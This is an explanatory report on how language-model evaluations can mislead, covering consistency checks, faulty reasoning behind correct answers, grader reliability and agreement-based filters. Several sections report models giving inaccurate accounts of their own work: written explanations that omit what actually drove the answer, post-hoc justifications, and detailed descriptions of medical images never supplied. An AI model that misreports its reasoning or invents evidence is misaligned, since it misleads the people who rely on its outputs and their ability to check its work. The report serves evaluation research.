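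In one case, researchers asked Cogito v2.1 to name the husband of the female star of *Gone with the Wind*. Its direct answer was Clark Gable, her co-star. When they asked the question in parts, it named Vivien Leigh and then both of her husbands, including Laurence Olivier, the expected answer. The disagreement between the two responses correctly flagged the direct answer as doubtful.

For these models, agreement among three sampled answers predicted correctness better than operadic consistency did. Combining the two raised the chance of ranking a correct answer above a wrong one by 5 to 13 points over three samples alone. The gain over ten samples was only 1 to 5 points, and on StrategyQA and DROP it was within the margin of error. Someone who already samples a thinking model ten times would therefore gain little from the extra check.

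### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Because operadic consistency tracks accuracy so closely, Bottman and colleagues also used it to estimate the accuracy of a model whose answers nobody has marked. For each benchmark, they set one model aside and fitted a straight line to the other eleven:

accuracy ≈ m × (share of consistent items) + b

They then put the remaining model's share of consistent items into the formula, compared the estimate with its true accuracy, and repeated this for each model. The estimates were off by 3.0 percentage points on average. The average error ranged from 2.1 points on StrategyQA to 4.7 on DROP, where the worst estimate was off by 13.1 points. The same procedure with ten sampled answers had an average error of 4.6 points.

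With an error of 3.0 points, the method can tell a weak model from a strong one, but it can't reliably separate two models only two points apart, because both estimates can be wrong in opposite directions. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the difference between two estimates has a 95% margin of about 10 points. The method would then put two models whose accuracies differ by two points in the right order about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A 500-question test with an answer key can't reliably detect such a small difference either, since each measured accuracy has a margin of about 4 points when it is near 50%.

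The method also needs an answer key to find the accuracy of the eleven other models, and anyone who has that key can use it to mark the twelfth. The estimate becomes useful when a company fits the line on marked questions and applies it to unmarked ones, such as its own customers' questions. The experiment didn't test this, because it used the same questions for all twelve models. A line fitted to one type of question might not estimate accuracy well on another.

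### Disagreement in stronger models

Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (February 2026). They put 1,433 questions to nine models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of which had access to outside information. Each model answered in three ways: directly, with a full list of sub-questions in one prompt, and with the sub-questions in separate prompts. The researchers checked every decomposition by hand.

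Splitting the questions raised the accuracy of smaller models by up to 29 points, but made little difference to the three strongest. Madhwal and colleagues found that those three models' direct and decomposed answers still agreed only around 70% of the time. Agreement ranged from 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue to 94% for GPT-5.1 on Mintaka, a set of easier questions.

When GPT-5.1's direct answer differed from the one it gave with the list of sub-questions, the direct answer was usually wrong. On the four benchmarks with published details, it was wrong in 66% to 86% of disagreements. But comparing the two answers found only 32% to 63% of the model's errors, because the rest appeared in both answers.

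When a model's direct and decomposed answers disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which one to trust, and often neither is correct. For GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Madhwal and colleagues report that both answers were wrong in 67% of the disagreements they analysed. This figure is probably too high. GPT-5.1's two answers differed on only about 19 of the 298 Mintaka questions, but the percentages published for that benchmark are only possible with at least 47 cases. GPT-5.1 got about that many questions wrong with at least one of the two methods, so the analysis seems to include questions where it gave the same wrong answer twice. Based on the study's other figures, both answers were wrong in a little under half of the true disagreements. In those cases, replacing the direct answer with the decomposed one would not have helped.

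### Other routes and bad decompositions

A model can answer a question correctly without guessing and still get one of its parts wrong. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for traces of the intermediate answer inside Llama 3 models. When a model had to give the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite appeared before the Spanish answer. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, it often gave the right year with no detectable trace of the director, apparently because it had learned to go straight from the film to the year. A model's accuracy on a task was only weakly related to whether such a trace appeared.

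In one of Madhwal and colleagues' examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly gave the birth date of the cover artist of *The Savage Frontier*, but named the wrong artist when asked who it was. A user who needed only the date would still have got the right answer. People do the same when they remember a fact but forget how they learned it.

Other direct routes are less trustworthy. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues use a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" only because her name and the country often appear together in its training data. That answer is right, but the same association would produce a wrong answer for an American actor born in a year when another country hosted the Games. Comparing the whole with its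 parts can't distinguish this association from a fact the model has properly learned. A tester could change the actor and see whether the answer changes as it should.

The decomposition may also be at fault. In the Eutychides example, the second part is what Sicyon is "a part of", with no mention of mythology. Corinthia is a reasonable answer, since Sicyon lies in that region of Greece, so the model was penalised for a badly written sub-question. Even the First Lady example can go wrong. If the model answers the first part with "1945", the second part has two possible answers, because Franklin Roosevelt and Harry Truman both held office that year.

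Such mistakes are common when a model writes the decompositions. Madhwal and colleagues checked 120 decompositions written by Qwen2.5-72B and found 103 valid, so about one in seven was faulty. If every model gets the same faulty decomposition, the comparison between models suffers less than the individual scores. But if each model writes its own, a model can look inconsistent because it is bad at splitting questions, or consistent because its sub-questions barely differ from the original.

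### What the score adds to accuracy

A correlation of 0.94 means that differences in accuracy account for about 88% of the variation in consistency between models. At 0.86 they account for 74%. A buyer who knows the accuracy of two systems therefore already knows most of what their consistency scores could reveal about their overall quality. The remaining variation may reflect a real difference in reliability, but it also includes chance, bad decompositions and scoring errors.

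The score can still show which answers to check. A system with 90% accuracy gets one answer in ten wrong, but the accuracy figure doesn't show which one. If a company can send doubtful answers to a person, it could reasonably prefer a system whose errors cause more disagreement between the answer to the whole question and the answers to its parts, even if its consistency score is lower.

The main difficulty in using this score to compare two equally accurate systems is that, like answer agreement, it counts repeated mistakes. On CRAG, one of Madhwal and colleagues' benchmarks, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had a direct accuracy of 64.4%. When given the list of sub-questions, Flash repeated its direct answer on 73.5% of the questions and Pro on 83.4%. The study's figures imply that Flash repeated about 90 correct answers and 29 wrong ones, and Pro about 96 and 40. Most of Pro's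 higher agreement therefore came from repeating mistakes, and a difference of six repeated correct answers on 163 questions is too small to favour either model. A buyer with an answer key would do better to compare how many items each system gets right both directly and through the parts than to compare agreement scores.

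## Correct answers reached by faulty reasoning

Comparing a model's direct answer to a question with its answers to the parts of the question tests its reasoning only indirectly. Most current models also write out some working, which a tester can examine, but accuracy doesn't measure it. A student who works out 7 × 8 + 10 as 54 + 10 = 66 has made two mistakes, but the answer is correct.

### How a wrong argument reaches a right answer

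Cancelling errors are only one way a model can reach a correct answer by faulty reasoning. It can guess, which works one time in five on average on a question with five options. It can recall the answer to a well-known problem and then write an argument to fit it. It can also use a shortcut, such as choosing "pneumonia" because the question mentions a cough and a fever, without using the X-ray.

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical example in *Beyond Correctness*. Four coins should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, but one is counterfeit and weighs too much or too little. The task is to find how many weighings on a balance it takes to identify the counterfeit. The model correctly answered two, but its solution began by weighing the 1 and 2 gram coins against the 3 and 5 gram coins and treated any tilt as a clue to the counterfeit. Genuine coins would also tilt the balance, with 3 grams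 on one side and 8 on the other, so the rest of the argument has no support.

A valid method starts by weighing the 1 and 2 gram coins against the 3 gram coin. If they balance, the 5 gram coin is counterfeit. If not, the second weighing puts the 2 and 3 gram coins against the 5 gram coin. If these balance, the 1 gram coin is counterfeit. If the pair of coins is heavier both times or lighter both times, the 2 gram coin is counterfeit. Otherwise, the 3 gram coin is. One weighing can't be enough, because it has only three possible outcomes and any of the four coins could be counterfeit.

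Ye and colleagues use a simple formula for such lucky successes. Suppose a model reasons validly on a share α of items and always gets those right, and that invalid reasoning leads to the right answer with probability ε. Then

accuracy = α + ε(1 − α).

A system with α = 90% and ε = 0 and a system with α = 80% and ε = 50% are both 90% accurate, but in the second system, one correct answer in nine comes from an invalid argument.

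In practice, the share of correct answers reached by faulty reasoning varies widely. Ye and colleagues had Claude review about 2,000 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model from 2024, and Claude found flawed reasoning in 26% of the correct ones. They attribute this partly to training that rewards only the final answer, because it rewards a lucky correct answer as much as a soundly reasoned one.

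That kind of training doesn't always produce bad reasoning. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) audited 1,768 correct solutions to logic problems from a model trained this way. It found that 94.6% of the steps were logically valid, and that the earlier steps supported the final answer in 89.4% of the solutions. These solutions averaged about 50 steps, so the 5.4% error rate means nearly three invalid steps per solution on average. For a model trained on worked proofs, 98.2% of the steps were valid, and the earlier steps supported the final answer in 97.7% of the solutions.

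### Grading by experts

Models did poorly in early tests that graded whole solutions. In 2025, Mahdavi and colleagues studied models' solutions to 455 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. When OpenAI's o1 gave the right final answer, its full solution was correct only 12.5% of the time. For DeepSeek R1, the figure was zero.

Somewhat newer models did much better on a different set of problems. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges, all former Olympiad contestants or people who had reached the last stages of national selection, graded 5,062 proofs from six models. For 112 problems with a definite final answer, the researchers kept only solutions that reached it, so that the judges could assess the reasoning behind correct answers. The reasoning was invalid in 8% of the correct answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and almost 30% of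 those from o3. If both models had answered 90% of the problems correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have given valid proofs for only about 83% of the problems and o3 for about 63%.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, sorted the errors in models' proofs into ten types. Six of them are:

| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Over-generalisation | Checking a claim for n = 1, 3 and 5, then declaring it true for every positive integer |
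| Logical violation | Concluding from a < b and c < d that a − c < b − d, which fails for 1 < 2 and 0 < 5 |
| Circular reasoning | Assuming B while proving that A implies B |
| Hidden assumption | Taking the derivative of a function without showing that it has one |
| Boundary neglect | Calling √x differentiable from 0 to 1, although it has no derivative at 0 |
| Incomplete proof | Proving that a condition is sufficient but not that it is necessary |

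Some of these errors are more likely than others to leave the final answer correct. A model that generalizes from three cases will often state the right formula, whereas a false step in algebra usually changes the result. The ten models in the study, all from 2025 or earlier, wrote correct proofs for between 14% and 59.5% of its 200 problems.

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 272 university-level problems. Forty-eight experts scored the proofs from 0 to 1, and a proof passed if it scored at least 0.9, which allows only minor gaps in the explanation. Gemini 3.0 Pro averaged 0.91 with a pass rate of 86.4%, and GPT-5 Pro averaged 0.84 with a pass rate of 76.8%. The averages include partial credit for unfinished or flawed proofs, so they make both models look more dependable than the pass rates do.

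Results also differed by field. Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both passed every problem on ordinary differential equations, but Sonnet passed only 27.3% in combinatorics. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that proofs about differential equations often follow a standard method, while combinatorics more often requires inventing a new object. These percentages are rough because each field had only 27 problems on average.

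### Proofs that a program can check

In some tests, a computer program grades the answers. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) describes one such test, ProofGrid, which has 15 tasks that involve writing, checking and completing proofs. The tasks use abstract logic, so knowing mathematical facts doesn't help. For most of them, the prompt explains a small proof language. The researchers tested 24 models released from late 2024 to early 2026.

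One of the simpler proofs derives A from three premises:

1. Either B is false, or "not A" implies C.
2. C implies that A is true and B is false.
3. B is true.

Suppose A is false. Because B is true, the first premise implies C, and the second premise then implies A, which contradicts the assumption. So A must be true.

In the basic writing task, models had to prove 400 such conclusions. A strict checker rejected any proof that broke the rules of the language. A lenient checker repaired slips such as a missing bracket or a misnamed rule, and rejected a proof only for a more serious error, such as a step that did not follow.

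In the basic checking task, models received 300 finished proofs, half of them wrong. They had to say whether each proof was correct and, if not, identify its first error. The researchers scored the bare verdict and the full answer separately:

| Model | Writing, lenient | Writing, strict | Checking, verdict only | Checking, verdict and error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 93% | 94% | 92% |
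| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 92% | 97% | 94% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 84% | 95% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 60% | 94% | 90% |
| o3 | 80% | 53% | 92% | 82% |
| o4-mini | 57% | 30% | 87% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 49% | 26% | 60% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 10% | 51% | 23% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 are one point apart under the lenient checker and nine points apart under the strict one. A misnamed rule hardly matters to a human reader, but it would stop a program that had to use the proof.

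On the checking task, models gave right answers more often than right explanations. GPT-4o's verdicts were no more accurate than chance, and its score fell by 28 points when it also had to find the error, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by only 3. Arkoudas and Batzoglou conclude that the gap shrinks in the best and largest models. They contrast this with a 2024 study by Nguyen and colleagues, which found a gap of about 16 points between correct answers and correct step-by-step reasoning, and found that the gap grew with model size.

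The two results are compatible. Nguyen and colleagues tested models with 7 billion to 175 billion parameters, including an early ChatGPT, and examined the reasoning behind the models' own answers to factual questions, while the ProofGrid gap concerns verdicts on existing proofs. Any such gap must also narrow as scores approach 100%, but this isn't the whole explanation. About 55% of GPT-4o's correct verdicts failed when it had to locate the error, compared with 3% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Since the companies don't publish the sizes of most of these models, ProofGrid can't show whether size or better training narrowed the gap.

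AI systems now produce proofs of major theorems in which a program such as Lean has verified every step, so none of these scores sets a limit on what AI can do in mathematics. A reader still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, but doesn't have to trust the model's reasoning. The checker also lets a system discard its failed attempts, so these proofs are weak evidence about how often a model's unchecked reasoning is valid.

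### Similar final answers, different proofs

A researcher could test whether equally accurate models reason equally well by choosing models with the same final-answer score and grading their working on the same problems. No study seems to have done this deliberately. The Open Proof Corpus comes close, because its judges graded both Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on problems with final answers, but Dekoninck and colleagues did not set out to match the models on accuracy.

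Comparisons across benchmarks suggest that models with similar final-answer scores can score very differently when their reasoning is checked. According to Arkoudas and Batzoglou, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 91% on the final answers in MATH-500 and DeepSeek V3.1 scores 91.5%. On ProofGrid's basic writing task, Gemini scored 94% and DeepSeek 49%, even with the lenient checker. o4-mini slightly outscored o3 on the final answers of a 2025 mathematics contest but was 23 points behind it on ProofGrid.

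Two models can therefore tie on final answers but differ greatly in their ability to write proofs. That difference doesn't mean DeepSeek's correct answers on MATH-500 came from bad reasoning, because the model may have been more familiar with competition mathematics than with a new proof language.

### How reliable the graders are

Human experts make mistakes too. In the Open Proof Corpus, two judges graded about 10% of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of those. If each judge is wrong with probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

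(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904,

which gives p ≈ 5%. The true error rate is higher if judges tend to miss the same subtle mistakes. GPT-5, acting as a judge, was 90.8% accurate when measured against the human grades.

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested six models as judges of Olympiad-level proofs. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. One strict prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27 points, mainly because the model rejected more correct proofs. When judges missed an error, they had often repeated the flawed argument and agreed with it, or filled a gap in the proof with their own argument. Combining 12 calls with varied instructions raised Qwen's balanced accuracy on one dataset from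 75.5% to 85.2%.

Grading errors make two models look more alike than they are. If a judge accepts a share s of valid solutions and a share f of flawed ones, a real difference d in validity is measured as d × (s − f). The factor s − f equals twice the judge's balanced accuracy minus 1. A real difference of 10 points would shrink to about 7.5 points with the best of these judges and 5.3 with the worst.

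This calculation assumes that the grader grades both models the same way and makes the same kinds of error on each. It also can't correct a general bias in the scores. Gonzalez and colleagues found that Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs in their study, while the experts passed 67.7%. Claude Opus 4.5's scores were up to 0.18 too high on average.

#### When the final answer is right

Model judges have particular trouble with bad reasoning that ends in a correct answer. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) took mathematics problems with correct solutions and damaged the reasoning without changing the answer. They removed a necessary fact from the problem, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, or replaced the argument with a circular one. Nine models then graded the results.

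All nine models could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems, and they caught at least 97.4% of flawed solutions when the final answer was wrong. When a flawed solution reached the right answer, o1 caught 25.2%, GPT-5 caught 51.6%, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, caught 83.4%. In a separate test on easier problems, 195 people caught 74.5% of such flaws and solved 80.8% of the problems.

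Whether some of these cases count as failures depends on how strict a grader should be. Models did worst on solutions with a deleted step, and people were close to chance on those too, perhaps because readers often fill in a missing step themselves. In another example, a toy collector has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The solution cites an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and asserts that there are 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, which Sun and colleagues count as a failure. But the solution also includes a valid check of the answer, that 20 and its double make 60, although it doesn't show how to find the 20.

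Sun and colleagues found stronger evidence by altering the internal activity of open models. When they replaced the activity produced by a valid final answer with the activity produced by an invalid one, the model's verdict on the solution often changed, so the final answer itself was influencing the verdict.

This is a problem for automatic filters that try to remove lucky solutions. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) have a model check the final answer, then check that every step follows. The filter was 93.5% accurate on 200 randomly chosen solutions. It may be less accurate on lucky solutions, because the first check can't catch them and the second is the kind of judgement that Sun and colleagues found unreliable.

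### Removing information the answer depends on

A tester can check a model's reasoning without grading it by removing information the model needs. If the model still answers correctly, it must have reached the answer another way. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Readiness* with 175 medical questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the accompanying image. Random guessing among the five options would score 20%. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.4% and 37.1%. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the images because it usually declined to answer, which is a better response than guessing.

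The answer options explain much of this success. When Gu and colleagues replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's score without images fell to 20%, the same as chance. With images, the same change raised its score to 90.9%, because the wrong options were easy to rule out.

Removing images can also distinguish models with nearly the same accuracy. On another set of medical questions, from the journal JAMA, o3 scored 84.75% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 84.84%. Without the images, o3 fell to 82.65% and Gemini to 74.93%, so Gemini's score depended more on the images. o3 may have been better at using the written case descriptions, which are legitimate evidence, so its smaller drop doesn't make it the worse model. The result would matter most to a buyer who needs a system to read images with little accompanying text.

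*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger version of this test on four models and six benchmarks. Without images or video, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on average, although random guessing would account for part of that. They often described images they had not been given in as much detail as real ones. GPT-5.1 usually did worse when told that the image was missing and asked to guess, so asking a model to guess may underestimate how many questions it can answer without the image.

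The strongest model depended least on such shortcuts. On MedXpertQA, a set of 2,000 medical questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 77.8% with images and 37.9% without. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.9% with them and 49.2% without. The newer model may have used the images more, or declined to answer more often without them.

Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without its image. Gemini 2.5 Pro had outscored GPT-5.1 on the full MedXpertQA, 65.9% to 65.5%, but GPT-5.1 scored higher on the remaining 514 questions, 41.1% to 39.1%. That lead is about ten questions, too small to show that either model is better at reading medical images.

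Testers can do something similar with text. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) includes a problem about a contest that awards points for correct answers and subtracts them for wrong ones. After the researchers removed the point values, a model made up its own and calculated an answer. Models do sometimes detect missing information. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), a model was asked for a total in dollars and responded that it couldn't calculate one without a price. When the question began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model used that price, although it appeared nowhere in the original problem. This is weaker evidence of faulty reasoning than the contest example, because "given that" can reasonably mean "assume that".

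A model that can answer correctly without an image may still use the image when it has one. To test this, Gu and colleagues replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that matched a different option. A model that relied on the image should have changed its answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, so it chose the option that matched the new image about half the time. Part of the drop may have occurred because some of the new images were harder to interpret.

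### The written reasoning and the actual process

Criticism of models' reasoning often mixes the claim that the written reasoning is invalid with the claim that it is not how the model reached its answer. A grader can judge validity from the text, but needs more than the text to establish how the model reached its answer.

A model's explanation can logically support its answer without accurately describing how the model reached it. For example, when a model describes a tumour in a scan that nobody supplied, the diagnosis may follow from the description even though neither is based on a scan. A model can also reach an answer through sound reasoning but leave an essential step out of its explanation.

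Several studies support the second claim. Ye and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that models' explanations can leave out hints in the prompt that influenced the answer, and Paul and colleagues (2024), who found that models don't reliably use their own intermediate steps. In ProofGrid, models often wrote a faulty step in a proof but rejected the same step when given it alone.

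Whether a model explains itself before or after answering also matters. Some of the made-up explanations that Gu and colleagues show came after GPT-5 had answered, when it was asked to justify its answer, so they couldn't have produced that answer. Reasoning written before the answer can affect it, because the model builds on what it has already written. Kelly and colleagues asked models the same easy questions several times and found that longer reasoning made most models' correct answers more repeatable. Such reasoning therefore probably helps produce the answer, even when it leaves out part of how the model got there.

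Which claim matters depends on how someone will use the output. A mathematician who wants to publish a proof needs the written argument to be valid, however the model found it. A hospital that wants correct diagnoses for new patients needs the model to base its diagnoses on the scans. It can test this by changing a scan and checking whether the diagnosis changes as it should.

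## When agreement signals a correct answer and when it signals a repeated mistake

Checking answers or reasoning takes an answer key or a competent grader, and companies often have neither for their customers' questions. A common substitute is answer agreement. The company asks a system the same question several times, accepts an answer that recurs, and sends the question to a person if none does. This catches a mistake only if the system answers differently on another run.

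### How agreement depends on the wrong answers

Suppose a model gives answer a to a question with probability qₐ on each run, and the runs are independent. Two runs both give that answer with probability qₐ², so the chance that they agree on any answer is

agreement = sum of qₐ² over all possible answers.

This sum is high whenever one answer dominates, whether that answer is right or wrong. If a model gives the same wrong answer to an item 95% of the time, agreement on that item is at least 0.95², or about 90%, while accuracy is at most 5%. High agreement also requires a dominant answer, because the sum of squares can't exceed the largest probability. If agreement is 90%, some answer has a probability of at least 90%. The model's success rate on the item is then either at least 90% or at most 10%, and agreement can't distinguish the two cases.

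To separate the two cases, let p be the item's success rate and C the chance that two wrong answers to it match. Then

agreement = p² + (1 − p)² × C.

The first term is the chance of repeating the correct answer, and the second is the chance of repeating a mistake. Averaged over all items, the first term is pass^2. The share of matching pairs that are correct is therefore pass^2 divided by average agreement. The table gives this share for an invented test in which every item has the same p and C:

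| Success rate p | All errors identical (C = 1) | Errors spread evenly over 3 answers (C = 1/3) | Errors spread evenly over 20 answers (C = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 25% | 69% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 80% | 94% | 98% | 99.7% |

A model that guesses at random among four options is right 25% of the time (p = 25%), and two of its wrong answers match a third of the time (C = 1/3). When two of its guesses match, they are right 25% of the time, the same as a single guess. On a test like this, a match is better evidence than a single answer only if p is greater than (1 − p) × C. That means p has to be above 50% if all errors are identical, but only above about 5% if they are spread evenly over 20 wrong answers.

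Real tests mix different kinds of items, which can make agreement much less useful. If a model always solves 80 of 100 items and repeats the same wrong answer each time it tries any one of the other 20, its answers agree 100% of the time on every item. Its matching answers are right 80% of the time, as often as its single answers.

More runs don't correct a repeated mistake, because a majority vote settles on the model's most likely answer even if that answer is wrong. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) defines the vote margin as the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely wrong answer. When the margin is negative, extra votes make a wrong result more likely. On 6.6% of the problems in MATH-500, the model produced the correct answer at least once but gave a particular wrong answer more often.

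### A consistent misreading

A study of eye charts from July 2026 shows how far consistency and accuracy can separate. Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026), in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, gave four chatbots charts of 61 letter Es, each turned to face left, right, up or down. On four of the charts, every E faced the same way. The researchers counted a response to one of these charts as consistent if it gave all the letters the same direction. In the chatbots' fast mode, the results were:

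| Chatbot | Consistent responses | Accuracy, all E charts | Accuracy, chart facing up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 100% | 97.0% | 96.6% |
| Claude | 100% | 76.3% | 0.0% |
| Grok | 98% | 64.1% | 64.3% |
| Gemini | 96% | 43.0% | 0.0% |

A company that screened these systems by consistency alone would have passed all four, including Gemini, which misread more than half of the letters. Gemini read the right-facing chart almost perfectly but scored 11% or less on the other three uniform charts. Its most common mistake was reporting that a letter faced right. Wasif and colleagues suggest that chatbots default to this answer when unsure because the letter E normally faces right.

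This kind of consistency compares letters within one response, so it differs from agreement between runs. A chatbot could read the first few letters and repeat the result for the rest. Claude's results are closer to a test of repeated runs. Its most common reading of each uniform chart stayed the same when the researchers changed the prompt or a different person ran the test, yet it got no letters right on the upward-facing chart, usually reporting that they faced down. Repeating the question in the same chat interface would not have revealed this error. An earlier test through Claude's API had found 100% accuracy on that chart, but the researchers did not always record the exact model version, so they could not tell whether the chat interface caused the error.

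### Why the least accurate models can be very consistent

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) compared consistency and accuracy in 34 models. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks in the original wording and five rewordings, and its consistency was how often it chose the same option all six times. More accurate models tended to be more consistent among those with more than 15 billion parameters (correlation 0.79), but less consistent among smaller ones (correlation −0.51).

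In these results, consistency plotted against accuracy forms a U, high at both ends and lower in the middle. At high accuracy, the correct option has such a high probability that rewording the question rarely changes the model's choice. In the middle, models' answers depend on the content of the question, but the options often have similar probabilities, so a small change in wording can change the choice.

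Lunardi and colleagues suggest that weak models may understand too little to react to a change of wording, but they add that this doesn't explain why the models whose answers change least are also the most often wrong. Their accuracy figures suggest that these models may simply choose the same position in the list every time, such as the first option. The six weakest models have almost identical scores on every benchmark, all between 22% and 27%, as six unrelated models would if each answered this way. Because the researchers kept the options in the same order, such answers would be perfectly consistent and right about a quarter of the time.

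Accuracy probably matters more than size. All the open models above 15 billion parameters averaged at least 72% accuracy, so the larger group contained no models near chance. The two correlations come mostly from different arms of the U. If a buyer is comparing two competent systems, both are on the right-hand arm, where greater consistency usually goes with greater accuracy. This is a tendency across models and benchmarks, and it doesn't guarantee that a particular repeated answer is correct.

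### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Task difficulty can also create a link between consistency and correctness, because a system is likely to be both consistent and correct on easy tasks and neither on hard ones. Comparing all tasks at once therefore makes consistency look like a better guide to correctness than it is among tasks of equal difficulty.

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (February 2026) ran four models as agents ten times on each of 200 questions, 8,000 runs in total. The agents had to search for documents, read them and combine facts from them. Mehta called a task consistent if the ten runs used at most two different sequences of actions, and inconsistent if they used four or more. The models answered 82% to 87% of their consistent tasks correctly, compared with 41% to 65% of their inconsistent ones.

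Mehta then divided the tasks into easy, medium and hard according to the average success of all four models. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate each model was on consistent tasks than on inconsistent ones, with two ways of grading the hard tasks:

| Model | All tasks | Easy | Medium | Hard, text matching | Hard, word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +26.1 | −0.5 | +6.4 | −5.8 | +9.7 |
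| GPT-5 | +32.8 | +6.8 | +15.0 | +8.9 | +16.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +45.3 | +16.5 | +34.3 | −4.2 | +11.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +17.6 | +11.2 | +6.7 | −5.6 | +8.9 |

Under text matching, the study's main grading method, the relationship between consistency and accuracy reversed on hard tasks for three of the four models. This method accepted an answer only if it contained the key's answer or the key's answer contained it, so it marked "Pasek and Paul" wrong because the key had "Pasek & Paul". When Mehta graded by shared words instead, the reversal disappeared. The reversal was also small and based on few tasks. Each model had only 9 to 20 consistent hard tasks, and for Claude, which had 20, a gap of 5.8 points is about one task.

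The agents repeated real mistakes on hard tasks. Text matching marked 52 of the 61 consistent cases wrong, and Mehta estimates that about 70% of those were genuine errors, which would mean about 60% of the consistent answers to hard tasks were wrong. The rate is high partly because Mehta counted a task as hard only if the models mostly failed it. But a user who doesn't know which tasks are hard can't tell these repeated mistakes from the repeated correct answers to easy tasks.

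After adjusting for difficulty, the link between consistency and accuracy stayed fairly strong for Gemini, was weak for GPT-5 and Llama, and disappeared for Claude. Claude was the most accurate and consistent of the four, but 61% of its errors came on tasks it handled consistently, compared with 25% of Llama's.

Agreement was still useful as a filter. When Mehta accepted an answer only if three runs agreed on it, Claude, GPT-5 and Llama were right 87% to 88% of the time, up from 74% to 82% on single runs. The filter left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered. It barely helped Gemini, whose accuracy rose from 72.2% to 73.4%.

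### Repeated mistakes in better models

As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes seem to repeat. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, define a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model gives at temperature 0 and repeats, in the same or equivalent words, in all 15 random samples. They tested nine Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters on trivia and science questions. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

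Consistency checks don't help detect such errors. For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, Tan and colleagues found that a check based on variation in meaning ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a correct one 88% of the time when the errors varied, but only 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance, when they were self-consistent. This follows largely from the definition, because an answer that never varies can't look more variable than a correct one.

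Larger models differ from smaller ones in more than accuracy, so Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with themselves, turning their extended reasoning on and off. Each answered every problem from five benchmarks eight times. The estimated chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match, C, was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, typically by about 0.13. Reasoning models fail on fewer and harder problems, which could have distorted the result, but C was also higher in all nine comparisons limited to problems that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode.

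The total number of repeated mistakes probably still fell, because errors matched somewhat more often but on far fewer problems. With reasoning off, Qwen3-8B made at least two errors on 117 of the 500 problems in MATH-500, and C averaged 0.38. With reasoning on, it made at least two errors on only 25 problems, and C averaged 0.51. Humanity's First Exam had a similar result for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose few failures mostly recurred on every run, although the scores don't show whether the wrong answers were identical.

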